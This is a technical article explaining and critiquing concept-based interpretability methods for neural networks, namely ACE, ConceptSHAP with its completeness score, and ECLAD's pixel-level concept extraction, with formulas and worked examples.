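To test the importance scores, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes, segmented them as before, and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then added concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, or removed them in the same order. For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. Adding the five most important concepts brought accuracy to about 80 per cent of its original level. Removing them caused the network to misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had got right.

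The comparison with random order counts concepts but ignores their size. If the important concepts tend to be large, adding five of them reveals more of the picture than adding five others. Grobrügge and colleagues repeated the test on 500 images from ten classes and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels covered. When they started with a fully covered image and revealed ACE's concepts in order of importance, the result was close to that of a random order. ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts once for a whole class, whereas the method of Grobrügge and colleagues ranks them separately for each image. Even so, the result casts doubt on how much of the original effect was due to the ranking.

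Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise a class when its concepts were out of place. They scattered patches of the class's four most important concepts over a blank image, making 100 such collages per class. The network classified more than 80 per cent of the collages correctly for 20 classes, including zebra and liner, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Chance among 1,000 classes is 0.1 per cent (the paper prints 0.001 per cent, probably because a percentage sign was added to the fraction 0.001). Basketball jerseys, zebra skin and the patterns of lionfish and king snakes all seemed to be enough for the network to recognise the class.

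This experiment is striking because the collages lack the real object's structure. A person would be unlikely to call a few scattered pieces of striped skin a zebra. The result agrees with other research in which image classifiers relied heavily on texture and local detail. It also makes the earlier finding about jerseys more convincing, since the network can apparently recognise "basketball" without a court or a game.

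However, the largest segments can contain most of an object. If a collage includes a nearly complete zebra, the correct label is little evidence that the network used the stripes. A successful collage also doesn't show that all four of its concepts contributed, because one could have been enough. In the classes where most collages failed, the arrangement of the parts may matter, or ACE may have missed something the network needs.

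### Stretched patches on a grey background

The main technical objection to ACE is that Inception-V3 learned from whole photographs, but ACE gives it segments, such as a piece of a van, that have been enlarged, distorted and surrounded with grey. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that few fill colours are neutral, so the grey and the segment's outline can affect the activations. Two unrelated segments might end up in the same cluster because they have similar outlines.

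Cropping also discards the size of the segment relative to the photograph. This sometimes helps. Ghorbani and colleagues show two car windows, one twice as big as the other, that ACE correctly assigned to the same concept. But the network may use size in its predictions, and ACE cannot detect this. For example, the wheels of a toy van on a table and a real van in the street could yield nearly identical patches.

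Ghorbani and colleagues concede that the similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion, but say that the resizing works well in practice. Their evidence is mostly the tests with people, which show that the clusters look sensible. Those tests can't show that a padded patch of tyre produces the same activations as the tyre did in the original photograph, where the input also included the road and the rest of the van.

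The padding could also affect the importance scores. In the released code, the random sets consist of ordinary images, while the concept examples are padded patches. A linear classifier might separate the two partly by the grey padding, and the resulting CAV would then point partly towards "padded patch" instead of entirely towards "tyre". The same error could affect every concept's score. One could measure it by scoring a random collection of padded patches from other classes, which should be unimportant.

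### Too many clusters, or too few

K-means puts each segment in one cluster, so a segment that contains both a police logo and part of a window has to count as one or the other. Using three sizes of segment helps a little, because the same pixels appear in one segment of each size and can contribute to up to three concepts. It doesn't help if the network responds both to a combination, such as a logo on a white door, and to each part separately.

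The opposite problem is that one concept can occupy several clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues report a class for which ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high scores. They leave open whether the network distinguishes the three or whether ACE should have merged them. When Huang and colleagues examined zebras, the three most influential concepts were also all stripes. TCAV scores each concept separately, so splitting "ocean" in three produces three high scores instead of dividing its importance among them. A user who reads only the top five concepts then sees just two others.

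The requirements that Ghorbani and colleagues set for a concept are part of the difficulty. One conference reviewer of their paper called the requirements ill-defined and noted that things with a common meaning can look very different. For example, the front and the side of a police van share few visual features. A method that clusters by appearance will tend to separate them, even if a person would use a single word for both.

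Some clusters make no sense. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that errors in segmentation, clustering or the measure of similarity can produce meaningless concepts. They describe these as rare, and none was among the five most important concepts of any of the 100 classes. Huang and colleagues found that many of the concepts for the class "tiger cat" looked like random patches. They took this as a sign that GoogleNet had not learned the class properly, which is plausible, because several of the images with that label showed tigers. But the cause could also have been bad segments, or patterns that the network distinguishes and people do not. ACE's output looks the same in all these cases. The reviewer who objected to the requirements also argued that nobody can use garbage concepts to debug the network.

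The user also has to choose the layer, the number of clusters and the segment sizes, which adds to the uncertainty. Not every network has a "mixed_8" layer, and the sample command in the released code uses GoogleNet and the layer "mixed4c". Huang and colleagues use the same network and layer, but with 10 clusters instead of the 25 in the original experiments. Textures and colours are easier to match in early layers, so the choice of layer can affect whether the list contains mostly surfaces or mostly objects. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings for each class, since a landscape may contain fewer concepts than a street. That would be sensible, but it would also let the user keep changing the settings until the list looks right.

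### What the filters remove

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a successor to ACE, notes that ACE needs rules of thumb to remove outliers. Grobrügge and colleagues object that ACE doesn't measure how much information these rules discard. The loss may be slight for police vans, because most of the discarded tyres resemble the 40 that remain, but it could be serious when an important pattern is rare.

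In an inspection of metal castings, 5 of 50 rejected parts might have a scratch, with each scratch falling in 6 segments across the three sizes, which gives 30 segments from 5 photographs. Even if k-means puts all 30 in a separate cluster, the cluster meets none of the three conditions for keeping it. ACE therefore drops it, although the network might reject every scratched part because of the scratch. In ImageNet, 50 images were enough, possibly because the same parts appear in most pictures of a class, as Ghorbani and colleagues suggest. Another of the paper's reviewers asked whether this depends on the dataset, and for defects it very probably does. More images would not help if scratches stayed equally rare, because the first two conditions require a fixed share of the photographs and the threshold for the third rises with the number of photographs.

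ACE is also limited to concepts that correspond to a group of neighbouring pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be hard to extract this way. For example, a segment cannot capture the number of wheels on a van or the position of the logo relative to the windows. If the network relies on such a feature, ACE may still return tyres, logos and windows as concepts with high scores, and those scores do not measure how much of the prediction these concepts leave unexplained.

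## How does ConceptSHAP divide importance among concepts?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and yet be far from enough to explain the predictions. They instead first measure how much a whole set of concepts explains, then divide that total among those concepts.

ConceptSHAP is a rule for dividing the completeness score among concepts. The paper that introduced it also contains a method for discovering concepts with a high completeness score. The score, the rule and the discovery method can be used separately, so an analyst could, for example, compute the completeness score of ACE's concepts.

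### Discarding everything except the concepts

Yeh and colleagues measure completeness by describing each image in terms of its concepts and testing how well the network can classify the image from that description alone.

Yeh and colleagues cut the network at a hidden layer, as TCAV does, but keep the positions of the activation map separate instead of flattening them into one long vector. In their example, the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, a common image classifier, has an activation map with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels. One photograph therefore yields 49 vectors of 512 numbers, and a concept is a direction in this 512-dimensional space. The network computes these vectors from the intact photograph, so the method does not need ACE's stretched patches and grey padding. The drawback is that each vector covers a large patch. Yeh and colleagues report that each position in this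 example depends on a square of 164 × 164 pixels, more than half the area of a 224 × 224 photograph.

Let $a(p)$ be the activation vector at position $p$, scaled to length one, and let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the concept vectors, also of length one. The inner product $a(p) \cdot c_j$ measures how similar the patch is to concept $j$. Products below a threshold $\beta$ become zero, because a low value means only that the patch does not resemble the concept:

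$$u_j(p) = \begin{cases} a(p) \cdot c_j & \text{if } a(p) \cdot c_j \geq \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad v(p) = \frac{u(p)}{\lVert u(p) \rVert}$$

The numbers in $v(p)$ are the concept scores at that position. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the products for three concepts are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The third is below the threshold, so it becomes zero, and dividing the other two by 0.5, the length of the vector, gives scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Products of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same scores, so $v(p)$ keeps the proportions of the concepts at a position but not their overall strength.

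With ten concepts, the 49 positions give 490 concept scores, but the head of the network takes an activation map of 25,088 numbers as input. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a mapping $g$ that turns the scores back into a full-sized activation map. In their experiments, $g$ is a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units. They keep the head fixed and adjust $g$ so that the head classifies as many images correctly as possible.

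The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with that of the original network:

$$\eta(C) = \frac{\max_g \Pr\left[\,y = \arg\max_k h_{l,k}(g(v(x)))\,\right] - r}{\Pr\left[\,y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\,\right] - r}$$

Here $C$ is the set of concepts, $v(x)$ contains the concept scores at all positions, $y$ is the correct label, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The probabilities are taken over validation images not used in training. For example, a network might classify animals into 50 classes with an accuracy of 0.9, where random guessing would achieve 0.02. If the head reaches 0.8 with the rebuilt activations, the completeness score is (0.8 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or about 0.89.

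Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the original head instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores. The measurement then accounts for the network's own architecture and weights, and training $g$ alone takes much less computation than training a whole classifier.

The formula counts correct labels, although the aim is to explain the network's predictions, which can be wrong. Suppose the original network and the rebuilt one both classify 90 per cent of the images correctly but make their mistakes on different images. They disagree on 20 per cent of the images, yet the completeness score is still 1. An engineer who wants to know why the network mistakes a Samoyed for a wolf needs to understand the cases that the score doesn't count. Replacing $y$ with the original network's prediction would solve this problem.

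The score also depends on the layer. Yeh and colleagues advise starting near the output, where the concepts are more abstract, and moving to earlier layers until the user is happy with one. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper objected that happiness is a very subjective criterion.

### When every concept but one is useless

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for completeness with the exclusive or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. In their example, each of $m$ patterns is present in half of the images, independently of the others, and a network outputs the XOR of all of them. With three patterns, an image that contains the first but not the second belongs to class 1 if the third is absent and to class 0 if it is present. Someone who knows only whether the first two patterns are present therefore has to guess the class. In general, any $m - 1$ of the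 patterns have a completeness score of 0, and all $m$ together have a score of 1.

TCAV can miss every one of these concepts, as the case of two patterns shows. A smooth function that agrees with XOR when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1 is

$$f(a, b) = a + b - 2ab, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1 - 2b$$

Images of class 1 contain exactly one of the patterns. The derivative is 1 for images with only the first pattern, where $b = 0$, and −1 for images with only the second, where $b = 1$. Half of the derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. TCAV's significance test treats this score as no effect, even though the network's output depends completely on the first pattern.

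Another reviewer called the XOR example pathological because some of the concepts usually provide part of the information on their own. That is a fair description of most photographs. For example, a rabbit's ears make "rabbit" more likely even if the rest of the animal is hidden. The same reviewer suspected that a search would struggle to find concepts that help only when all of them are present, since improving only one would bring no gain. Yeh and colleagues did include several XORs in the labels of the synthetic images they used to test whether their method recovers planted shapes.

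### Searching for a complete set

The discovery method adjusts the concept vectors and $g$ together, by gradient descent, to maximise

$$\log h_{l,y}(g(v(x))) + R(c)$$

where $h_{l,y}$ is now the probability that the head assigns to the correct label. The first term, averaged over the training images, stands in for accuracy, which gradient descent cannot optimise directly because a small change in $g$ usually leaves every label the same. The indirect supervision comes from the network and the class labels.

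High completeness alone would not make the concepts recognisable. A direction in latent space could carry useful information and still have a different-looking object in each of its example patches. The regulariser $R$ is meant to prevent this:

$$R(c) = \lambda_1 \frac{\sum_{k} \sum_{p \in T_k} a(p) \cdot c_k}{mK} \; - \; \lambda_2 \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k}{m(m-1)}$$

$T_k$ contains the $K$ training patches most similar to concept $k$. The first term rewards a concept for being close to these patches, so that the patches resemble one another and a person can see what the concept is. The second penalises concepts that point in similar directions. Yeh and colleagues set $K$ to half the average number of images in a class, and recommend making $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as large as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

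The second term is a rather weak protection against duplicates, because it averages over all pairs. With 70 concepts there are 4,830 ordered pairs, and two identical vectors raise the average by only 2/4,830, or 0.0004. Since all the vectors have length one, the sum in the numerator also equals

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j c_j \Big\rVert^2 - m$$

The penalty is therefore smallest whenever the vectors sum to zero, which can happen even if some of them are identical.

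Principal component analysis (PCA), a seemingly simpler alternative, finds the directions in which the activations vary most, so it would drop a direction that varies little but has a large effect on the output. It also does nothing to make the examples of a direction look alike. In a 2019 preprint of the paper, Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a version of completeness based on squared error, but only under very strict conditions. One condition is that the head preserves the distances between activations, which isn't true of real networks.

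This method looks for a single set of concepts for all classes, whereas ACE searches one class at a time. The search took Yeh and colleagues about three hours on one graphics card for the animal photographs described below, including the ConceptSHAP calculation, and less than 20 minutes for the film reviews.

### Dividing the total

If two concepts carry the same information, removing either one from the set leaves the completeness score unchanged. Measuring a concept's importance by how far the score falls when it is removed would therefore make both appear unimportant. Measuring it by adding each concept to an empty set would instead give both full credit for the same information.

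ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. One adds the concepts one at a time and records how much each raises the completeness score when it arrives. The increase depends on the order, so one takes the average over all possible orders. For concept $i$ this average is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)! \, |S|!}{m!} \left[ \eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S) \right]$$

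where $S$ is a set of concepts that arrive before concept $i$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those concepts do. In the XOR example, only the last concept to arrive raises the score, and it raises it from 0 to 1. Each concept is last in one order out of $m$, so each receives $1/m$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of these requirements:

- Efficiency: the scores of the concepts add up to the completeness score of the whole set.
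- Symmetry: two concepts receive the same score if they always add the same amount to any set of other concepts.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything receives zero.
- Additivity: if a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its two shares.

Now take three concepts, of which the first two are duplicates. Concepts 1 and 2 have a completeness score of 0.6, whether alone or together, and concept 3 always adds 0.3. There are six orders:

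| Order of arrival | Concept 1 adds | Concept 2 adds | Concept 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 0.9, as efficiency requires. But all three concepts now appear equally important, even though the pattern behind the first two is worth twice as much as the third. If there were another duplicate, each copy would receive 0.2 and concept 3 would rank first. TCAV has the opposite problem, since it gave each of ACE's three ocean concepts a high score. Neither set of scores shows whether the list contains duplicates.

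The formula requires the completeness score of every subset of the concepts. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but 53 have about nine quadrillion, so Yeh and colleagues use KernelSHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee developed for scoring input features. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression that approximates each subset's completeness as the sum of its members' scores. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

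A concept that matters greatly for rabbits may be irrelevant for whales, so ConceptSHAP scores can also be computed for each class. This version replaces the accuracy in the numerator of the completeness score with the accuracy on images of that class, and chance with the chance level for the class. The denominator still uses the network's accuracy on all classes. As a result, the average of a concept's class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class, equals its overall ConceptSHAP score. However, the completeness score of a class is no longer a true share, because it can exceed 1. If the network's overall accuracy is 0.9, the chance level is 0.02 and the rebuilt network recognises every rabbit, completeness for "rabbit" is 0.98/0.88, or about 1.11.

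### Animals and their backgrounds

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to Inception-V3, the network that Ghorbani and colleagues had used for ACE. The network classified photographs from the Animals with Attributes dataset into 50 kinds of animal. There were 26,905 training images and 2,965 evaluation images, and the network's accuracy was 0.9.

Yeh and colleagues asked for 70 concepts, then removed one of any two whose vectors had an inner product above 0.95, which left 53. Almost a quarter of the concepts were therefore near-copies of others, despite the penalty on similar directions. The researchers call the removal ad hoc, but it was sensible because the duplicates would otherwise have split the credit. However, a cut-off of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and concepts slightly further apart could still be nearly the same.

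Many of the concepts that remained were important for several classes. Rabbits, squirrels and weasels shared a concept of oval heads with large, round black eyes. Another concept, the head of a bobcat, was also important for lions, leopards and tigers, and even for antelopes and gorillas. Others were backgrounds, such as patches of grass, which were important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The preprint also lists a sandy texture, a view of sky or ocean, and a grey surface like an asphalt road.

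The backgrounds are probably the most useful finding for someone checking the network. If grass counts towards "rabbit", the network may fail on a rabbit in a kitchen. Because classes share concepts, an engineer can also see which other classes might have the same weakness. But Yeh and colleagues did not test the network on animals against unusual backgrounds, and a high ConceptSHAP score for grass shows only that grass helps $g$ recover the labels.

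For each class, Yeh and colleagues publish only the concepts with the highest ConceptSHAP scores among those whose example patches have an average inner product above 0.8 with the concept vector. This excludes even very important concepts if their examples are incoherent. They suggest that such a concept, in a set with high completeness, may be a sign that the network relies on something people find hard to understand. These concepts would be worth showing too, with a warning.

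The discovered concepts had higher completeness scores than those from PCA, k-means or ACE, as expected, because the method, unlike the others, optimises completeness. Removing the completeness term made the concepts much less complete, which is more informative because it shows that the regulariser alone does not produce a sufficient set.

In a small study, ten people saw four patches of a concept and chose which of three further patches belonged with them. They chose correctly 73 per cent of the time for the new method, 60 per cent for k-means and 27 per cent for PCA. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Each method was tested on three concepts, giving 30 answers, so the new method beat k-means by only four answers. The study gives good evidence that PCA does worse than the other two methods, but little evidence that those two differ.

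### Four concepts in film reviews

The method also works on text. Yeh and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 37,500 IMDB film reviews to decide whether each was positive or negative, and tested it on 12,500 others. The network's accuracy was 0.9. A patch here is ten consecutive words.

Four concepts were enough for a completeness score of 0.97. Guessing between two classes gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the accuracy with the concepts alone must have been about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888, slightly below the original accuracy of about 0.9. The paper lists the most frequent words in the 500 patches closest to each concept.

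| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding its phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies, like, character, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The last column comes from a test of whether the concepts can change the network's output. Yeh and colleagues added five phrases from a concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Without added text, the average was 0.516. To check whether any added text would disturb the network, they also tried five random sentences, which changed the average only to 0.498. The effects in the table are therefore due to the content of the phrases.

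This is a stronger test than looking at examples, because it changes the input and measures the response of the actual network, without $g$. It also ranks the concepts differently from ConceptSHAP. Compared with the random sentences, the phrases of concept 1 moved the prediction most, followed by concepts 4, 2 and 3, whereas ConceptSHAP puts concept 2 first and concept 4 last. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may help with mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 would miss, and so contribute more to completeness. This is plausible, because a word like "awful" can have a large effect in the reviews that contain it and still add little accuracy if those reviews are easy to classify without it.

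By the efficiency requirement, the four published ConceptSHAP values should add up to 0.97, but they add up to 0.901. Rounding could account for at most 0.007 of the 0.069 difference. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy in the paper or in the appendix to the preprint.

The gap may come from the regression in KernelSHAP, which is guaranteed to give the exact total only if the total is imposed as a constraint. With only 16 subsets, though, they could have calculated the Shapley values exactly. Or the two results may come from different versions of $g$, since each round of training can end with a slightly different accuracy. The gap of 0.069 corresponds to less than three percentage points of accuracy on this task. Whatever the cause, concepts 1 and 2 differ by only 0.026, so their order is too uncertain to need an explanation.

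### Can the mapping find a shortcut?

The most serious doubt about completeness is that $g$ is itself a network, trained only to make the head output the correct label and not required to reproduce the original activations. In principle, $g$ could learn to identify a rabbit from the concept scores and then produce one standard activation map that the head always classifies as "rabbit". The head would then contribute almost nothing, which undermines the argument that keeping it ties the measurement to the original network.

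Such a shortcut could give credit to the wrong concept. Suppose a network recognises wolves by their ears, but nearly all the wolves in the data stand in snow. The activations at the cut may encode snow, even though the head doesn't use it. A trained $g$ can turn "snow" into the activations for a wolf's ears, and snow will then get a high completeness score. TCAV would be less likely to make this mistake, because it measures how the head responds to a change in the snow direction.

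Yeh and colleagues have a partial answer. They measure completeness on validation images, so $g$ cannot score well by memorising the training set. Their version without the completeness term also shows that $g$ cannot recover the labels from just any set of coherent concepts. But neither point shows that the network uses the information as $g$ does. In the full method, the concepts and $g$ are trained together on the same objective, so the search may favour directions that are easy for $g$ to use.

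One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how the results depend on the architecture of $g$, and raised the paper's score after reading the reply. The meta-review also describes the reviewers' doubts about the methodology as convincingly addressed. A user who still has doubts could try a linear $g$, an option Yeh and colleagues mention, because it is less able to do the classifying itself. They could also compare the rebuilt activations with the originals, and compute the completeness of the same number of random directions. If random directions score nearly as high, a user learns little about the concepts from the score. Later frameworks, such as *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026), are designed to guarantee completeness.

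### Credit shared between correlated concepts

Removing duplicates deals with concepts that point in almost the same direction, but not with concepts that look different and appear in the same images. In photographs of police vans, tyres and asphalt nearly always occur together, but their vectors may be far apart. If the network relies only on the tyres, $g$ can still predict the tyres from the asphalt. Each concept alone might then have a completeness score of 0.6, and so might the pair. As with concepts 1 and 2, asphalt would receive half the credit even though the network does not use it.

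This division is a reasonable measure of how much each concept reveals about the label, because the two are interchangeable in the data, but it is misleading as an account of what the network computes. The symmetry requirement does not resolve this, because it guarantees equal importance only for concepts that contribute equally to completeness, and completeness cannot distinguish a cause from something that regularly accompanies it.

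The scores also depend on which other concepts are in the set. If the search does not return asphalt, the score for tyres doubles, although the network has not changed. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) reports that importance scores in concept explanations more generally vary with the choice of concepts and the dataset used to compute them. It recommends estimating the uncertainty of each score instead of giving a single number.

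As a simple precaution, the user can compute completeness for pairs of concepts as well as for single ones. If two concepts score 0.6 each and 0.6 together, they are substitutes, and the user can merge them before calculating ConceptSHAP. In the example with three concepts, the merged pair would receive 0.6 and concept 3 would keep its 0.3. The user would still have to change either the tyres or the asphalt in the images, without changing the other, to find out which one the network uses.

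## How does ECLAD find and locate concepts pixel by pixel?

ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors) assigns every pixel to a concept and measures how sensitive the prediction is at that pixel. In principle, it can therefore separate two concepts even if they always occur together. For example, tyres and asphalt appear in the same photographs of police vans but occupy different pixels.

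Like ACE, ECLAD, by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, clusters activations and uses gradients to score the clusters. But it describes single pixels instead of patches, combines several layers instead of using one, and runs once for all classes. It can also mark where each concept appears in a new image. For example, an inspector looking at a rejected casting could see whether an area of the metal belongs to the concept "scratch" or "edge".

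### One vector for every pixel

ECLAD passes the whole photograph through the network and records the activation maps at several layers. The published experiments use four, spread over the depth of the network. In VGG-16, for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, these maps have 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 positions. ECLAD enlarges each map to the size of the photograph and joins them:

$$d(p) = \big[\, U(f_{l_1}(x))(p), \; \dots, \; U(f_{l_4}(x))(p) \,\big]$$

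Here $p$ is a pixel, and $U$ is bilinear interpolation, which fills in each missing value with a weighted average of the four nearest known ones. The vector $d(p)$ is the pixel's local aggregated descriptor (LAD). The four maps in VGG-16 have 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, so each LAD contains 1,408 numbers.

In the early maps, a pixel on a scratch may look the same as a pixel on any other thin dark line. The later maps also depend on the surroundings, such as the smooth metal on both sides. The LAD contains both kinds of information. ECLAD computes it from the intact photograph, so it doesn't need ACE's grey padding or stretched patches.

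Enlarging a map does not add detail. The 7 × 7 map has one vector for each square of 32 × 32 pixels, and the interpolation only smooths the steps between squares, so sharp differences between neighbouring pixels have to come from the earlier maps.

The layers also have unequal influence on the clustering, which compares LADs by their Euclidean distance. The squared distance from a LAD to a cluster centre $\gamma_j$ is a sum over the layers:

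$$\lVert d(p) - \gamma_j \rVert^2 = \sum_{l} \lVert d_l(p) - \gamma_{j,l} \rVert^2$$

The definition does not put the layers on a common scale, so a layer with many channels or large activations has more influence. In VGG-16, the two deepest layers supply 1,024 of the 1,408 numbers.

### Clustering pixels from every class

The experiments use up to 200 images per class. Two classes can therefore produce about 20 million LADs from 400 images, which would need more than 100 gigabytes for VGG-16. ECLAD therefore uses minibatch k-means, a version of k-means that reads the data in small portions. Posada-Moreno and colleagues processed two images at a time, or 100,352 LADs. Each portion moves the centres only a little, and a centre moves less as it accumulates LADs, so it settles near the average of those LADs.

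The final centres, called centroids, define the concepts. Because all classes go into the same clustering, a wheel can be one concept for both police vans and ambulances. ACE would return a separate wheel concept for each class, and the user would have to notice that they match.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that directions such as CAVs can fail to separate concepts when the activations are not centred on zero, because different concepts can then lie in roughly the same direction. Centroids avoid this problem, but they are sensitive to the strength of a response. If a deep scratch produces activations five times as large as those of a faint scratch in every channel, the two activation vectors point in the same direction but may be far apart, so k-means could group the faint scratch with the plain metal.

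ECLAD also has no rule that removes rare clusters, so unlike ACE, it would not discard the scratches in 5 of 50 castings. But it could still miss them, because k-means will give a very small group its own centre only if the group lies far from everything else. If scratches cover 1 per cent of the pixels in a tenth of the images, they account for only one LAD in a thousand.

### Where is the concept?

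To find concept $j$ in an image, ECLAD compares the LAD of each pixel with all the centroids and produces a mask:

$$m_j(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma_j \text{ is the centroid nearest to } d(p) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The example images show the concept at full brightness and dim the pixels outside its mask by a factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, those pixels keep a fifth of their brightness. The viewer sees the scratch on the casting, which is easier to interpret than a cut-out patch.

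ECLAD derives the borders of the mask from the network's activations, whereas ACE uses SLIC. If the network does not distinguish a scratch from the metal around it, ECLAD will not outline the scratch, even if it is clearly visible.

ECLAD assigns every pixel to exactly one concept and has no category for "none of these". If a casting has an oil stain and the images used for clustering had none, ECLAD will still assign the stain to the nearest centroid, and an inspector may see it marked as a scratch. A limit on the distance to the centroid would be a simple way to flag such pixels.

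### From gradients to an importance score

For the importance score, ECLAD computes the gradient of a class score with respect to each of the four activation maps. It enlarges and joins these gradients in the same way as the maps, which gives a vector $\delta_k(p)$ for each pixel and class $k$. The sensitivity of the pixel is the dot product of this vector and the LAD:

$$s_k(p) = \delta_k(p) \cdot d(p)$$

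If a LAD had only two channels, with values 3 and 1, and the gradients were 0.2 and −0.4, the sensitivity would be 0.2 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. This is roughly how much the class score would fall if the activations at that pixel were zero. Unlike the TCAV score, ECLAD's score depends on the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign.

ECLAD then averages the sensitivities over all pixels of the concept, once for the images of class $k$ and once for all other images. The contrastive sensitivity is the difference:

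$$\text{CS}_{jk} = \bar{s}_{jk}^{\text{ in class } k} - \bar{s}_{jk}^{\text{ in other classes}}$$

If the concept never appears in the other classes, the average for class $k$ stands alone. With 10 concepts and 1,000 classes there would be 10,000 of these numbers, so ECLAD keeps only the largest for each concept, ignoring the sign, and divides it by the largest for any concept:

$$\text{RI}_j = \frac{\text{CS}_{j k_j}}{\max_{i,k} |\text{CS}_{ik}|}, \qquad k_j = \arg\max_k |\text{CS}_{jk}|$$

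This is the relative importance. The example below uses invented sensitivities towards the class "defective" and assumes that those towards "good" give no larger differences.

| Concept | Average in defective parts | Average in good parts | Contrastive sensitivity | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Well-formed edge | −0.3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.5 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

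The scratch scores 1 because it has the largest contrastive sensitivity. Some concept always has the largest, so the top score does not show that the network depends heavily on any of them. The edge's negative score means it counts against "defective" more strongly in defective parts than in good ones. The background raises the score for "defective" by the same amount in every image, so the subtraction removes its effect. Posada-Moreno and colleagues intend this, because an effect that is the same in every image cannot distinguish the classes. The background could still matter to the manufacturer if the factory later changed it.

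A user can also average the sensitivities over a concept's pixels in one image, which turns the global list into a local explanation of that image. For the inspector with a rejected casting, this would give separate scores for the dark edge and the shiny patch if they belong to different concepts.

### What the subtraction can hide

The contrastive sensitivity does not account for how often a concept appears, because it averages only over the pixels where the concept is present. For the network that labels a Samoyed as a wolf because of the snow, snow might appear in most photographs of wolves and a few of dogs, with an average sensitivity towards "wolf" of 0.5 in both. The contrastive sensitivity would then be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and ECLAD would rate snow as unimportant. Without the few snowy dogs, there would be nothing to subtract and the contrastive sensitivity would be 0.5.

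A handful of images would thus give the same network a very different explanation. Errors in the masks could have a similar effect, since assigning a few pixels of a good casting to "scratch" is enough to create an average for the subtraction. A user looking for shortcuts should therefore inspect the two averages as well as their difference.

Enlarging the gradients has a less obvious consequence. In a network without bias terms, whose hidden units only set negative values to zero, the products of gradient and activation add up to the raw class score $S_k$ at every layer:

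$$\sum_{q} \nabla_{a_l(q)} h_{l,k} \cdot a_l(q) = S_k$$

where $q$ runs over the positions of the activation map. ECLAD then spreads each position of the 7 × 7 map over about 1,024 pixels, and each position of the 56 × 56 map over only 16. Averaged over the image, the deepest layer therefore contributes about 64 times as much as the earliest and roughly three quarters of the total. Real networks have bias terms, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the importance score depends mostly on the layer with the coarsest locations.

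This limits how well ECLAD can separate tyres from asphalt. If the network uses only the tyres, the gradients at distant asphalt should be close to zero. Asphalt right next to a tyre falls in the same square of the coarse map, so it will probably receive some of the tyre's importance.

### Retinas and castings

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tried ECLAD on two practical tasks. For each, they trained a DenseNet-121 and extracted ten concepts from it. A DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network whose layers pass their outputs to all later layers in the same block. They compared the concepts by eye with the signs that experts use. The images had no annotations of these signs, so there was no independent check on the matches.

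One network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, on the same scale as in the TCAV study. The most important concept, with a score of 1.0, seemed to correspond to micro-aneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Exudates, deposits that leak from damaged vessels, scored 0.8. Two concepts with different formations of blood vessels scored 0.7 and 0.57. The contrastive sensitivities could have revealed the confusion between grades 1 and 2 that TCAV helped to explain, but the relative importance could not, because it does not show which grade a sign counts towards.

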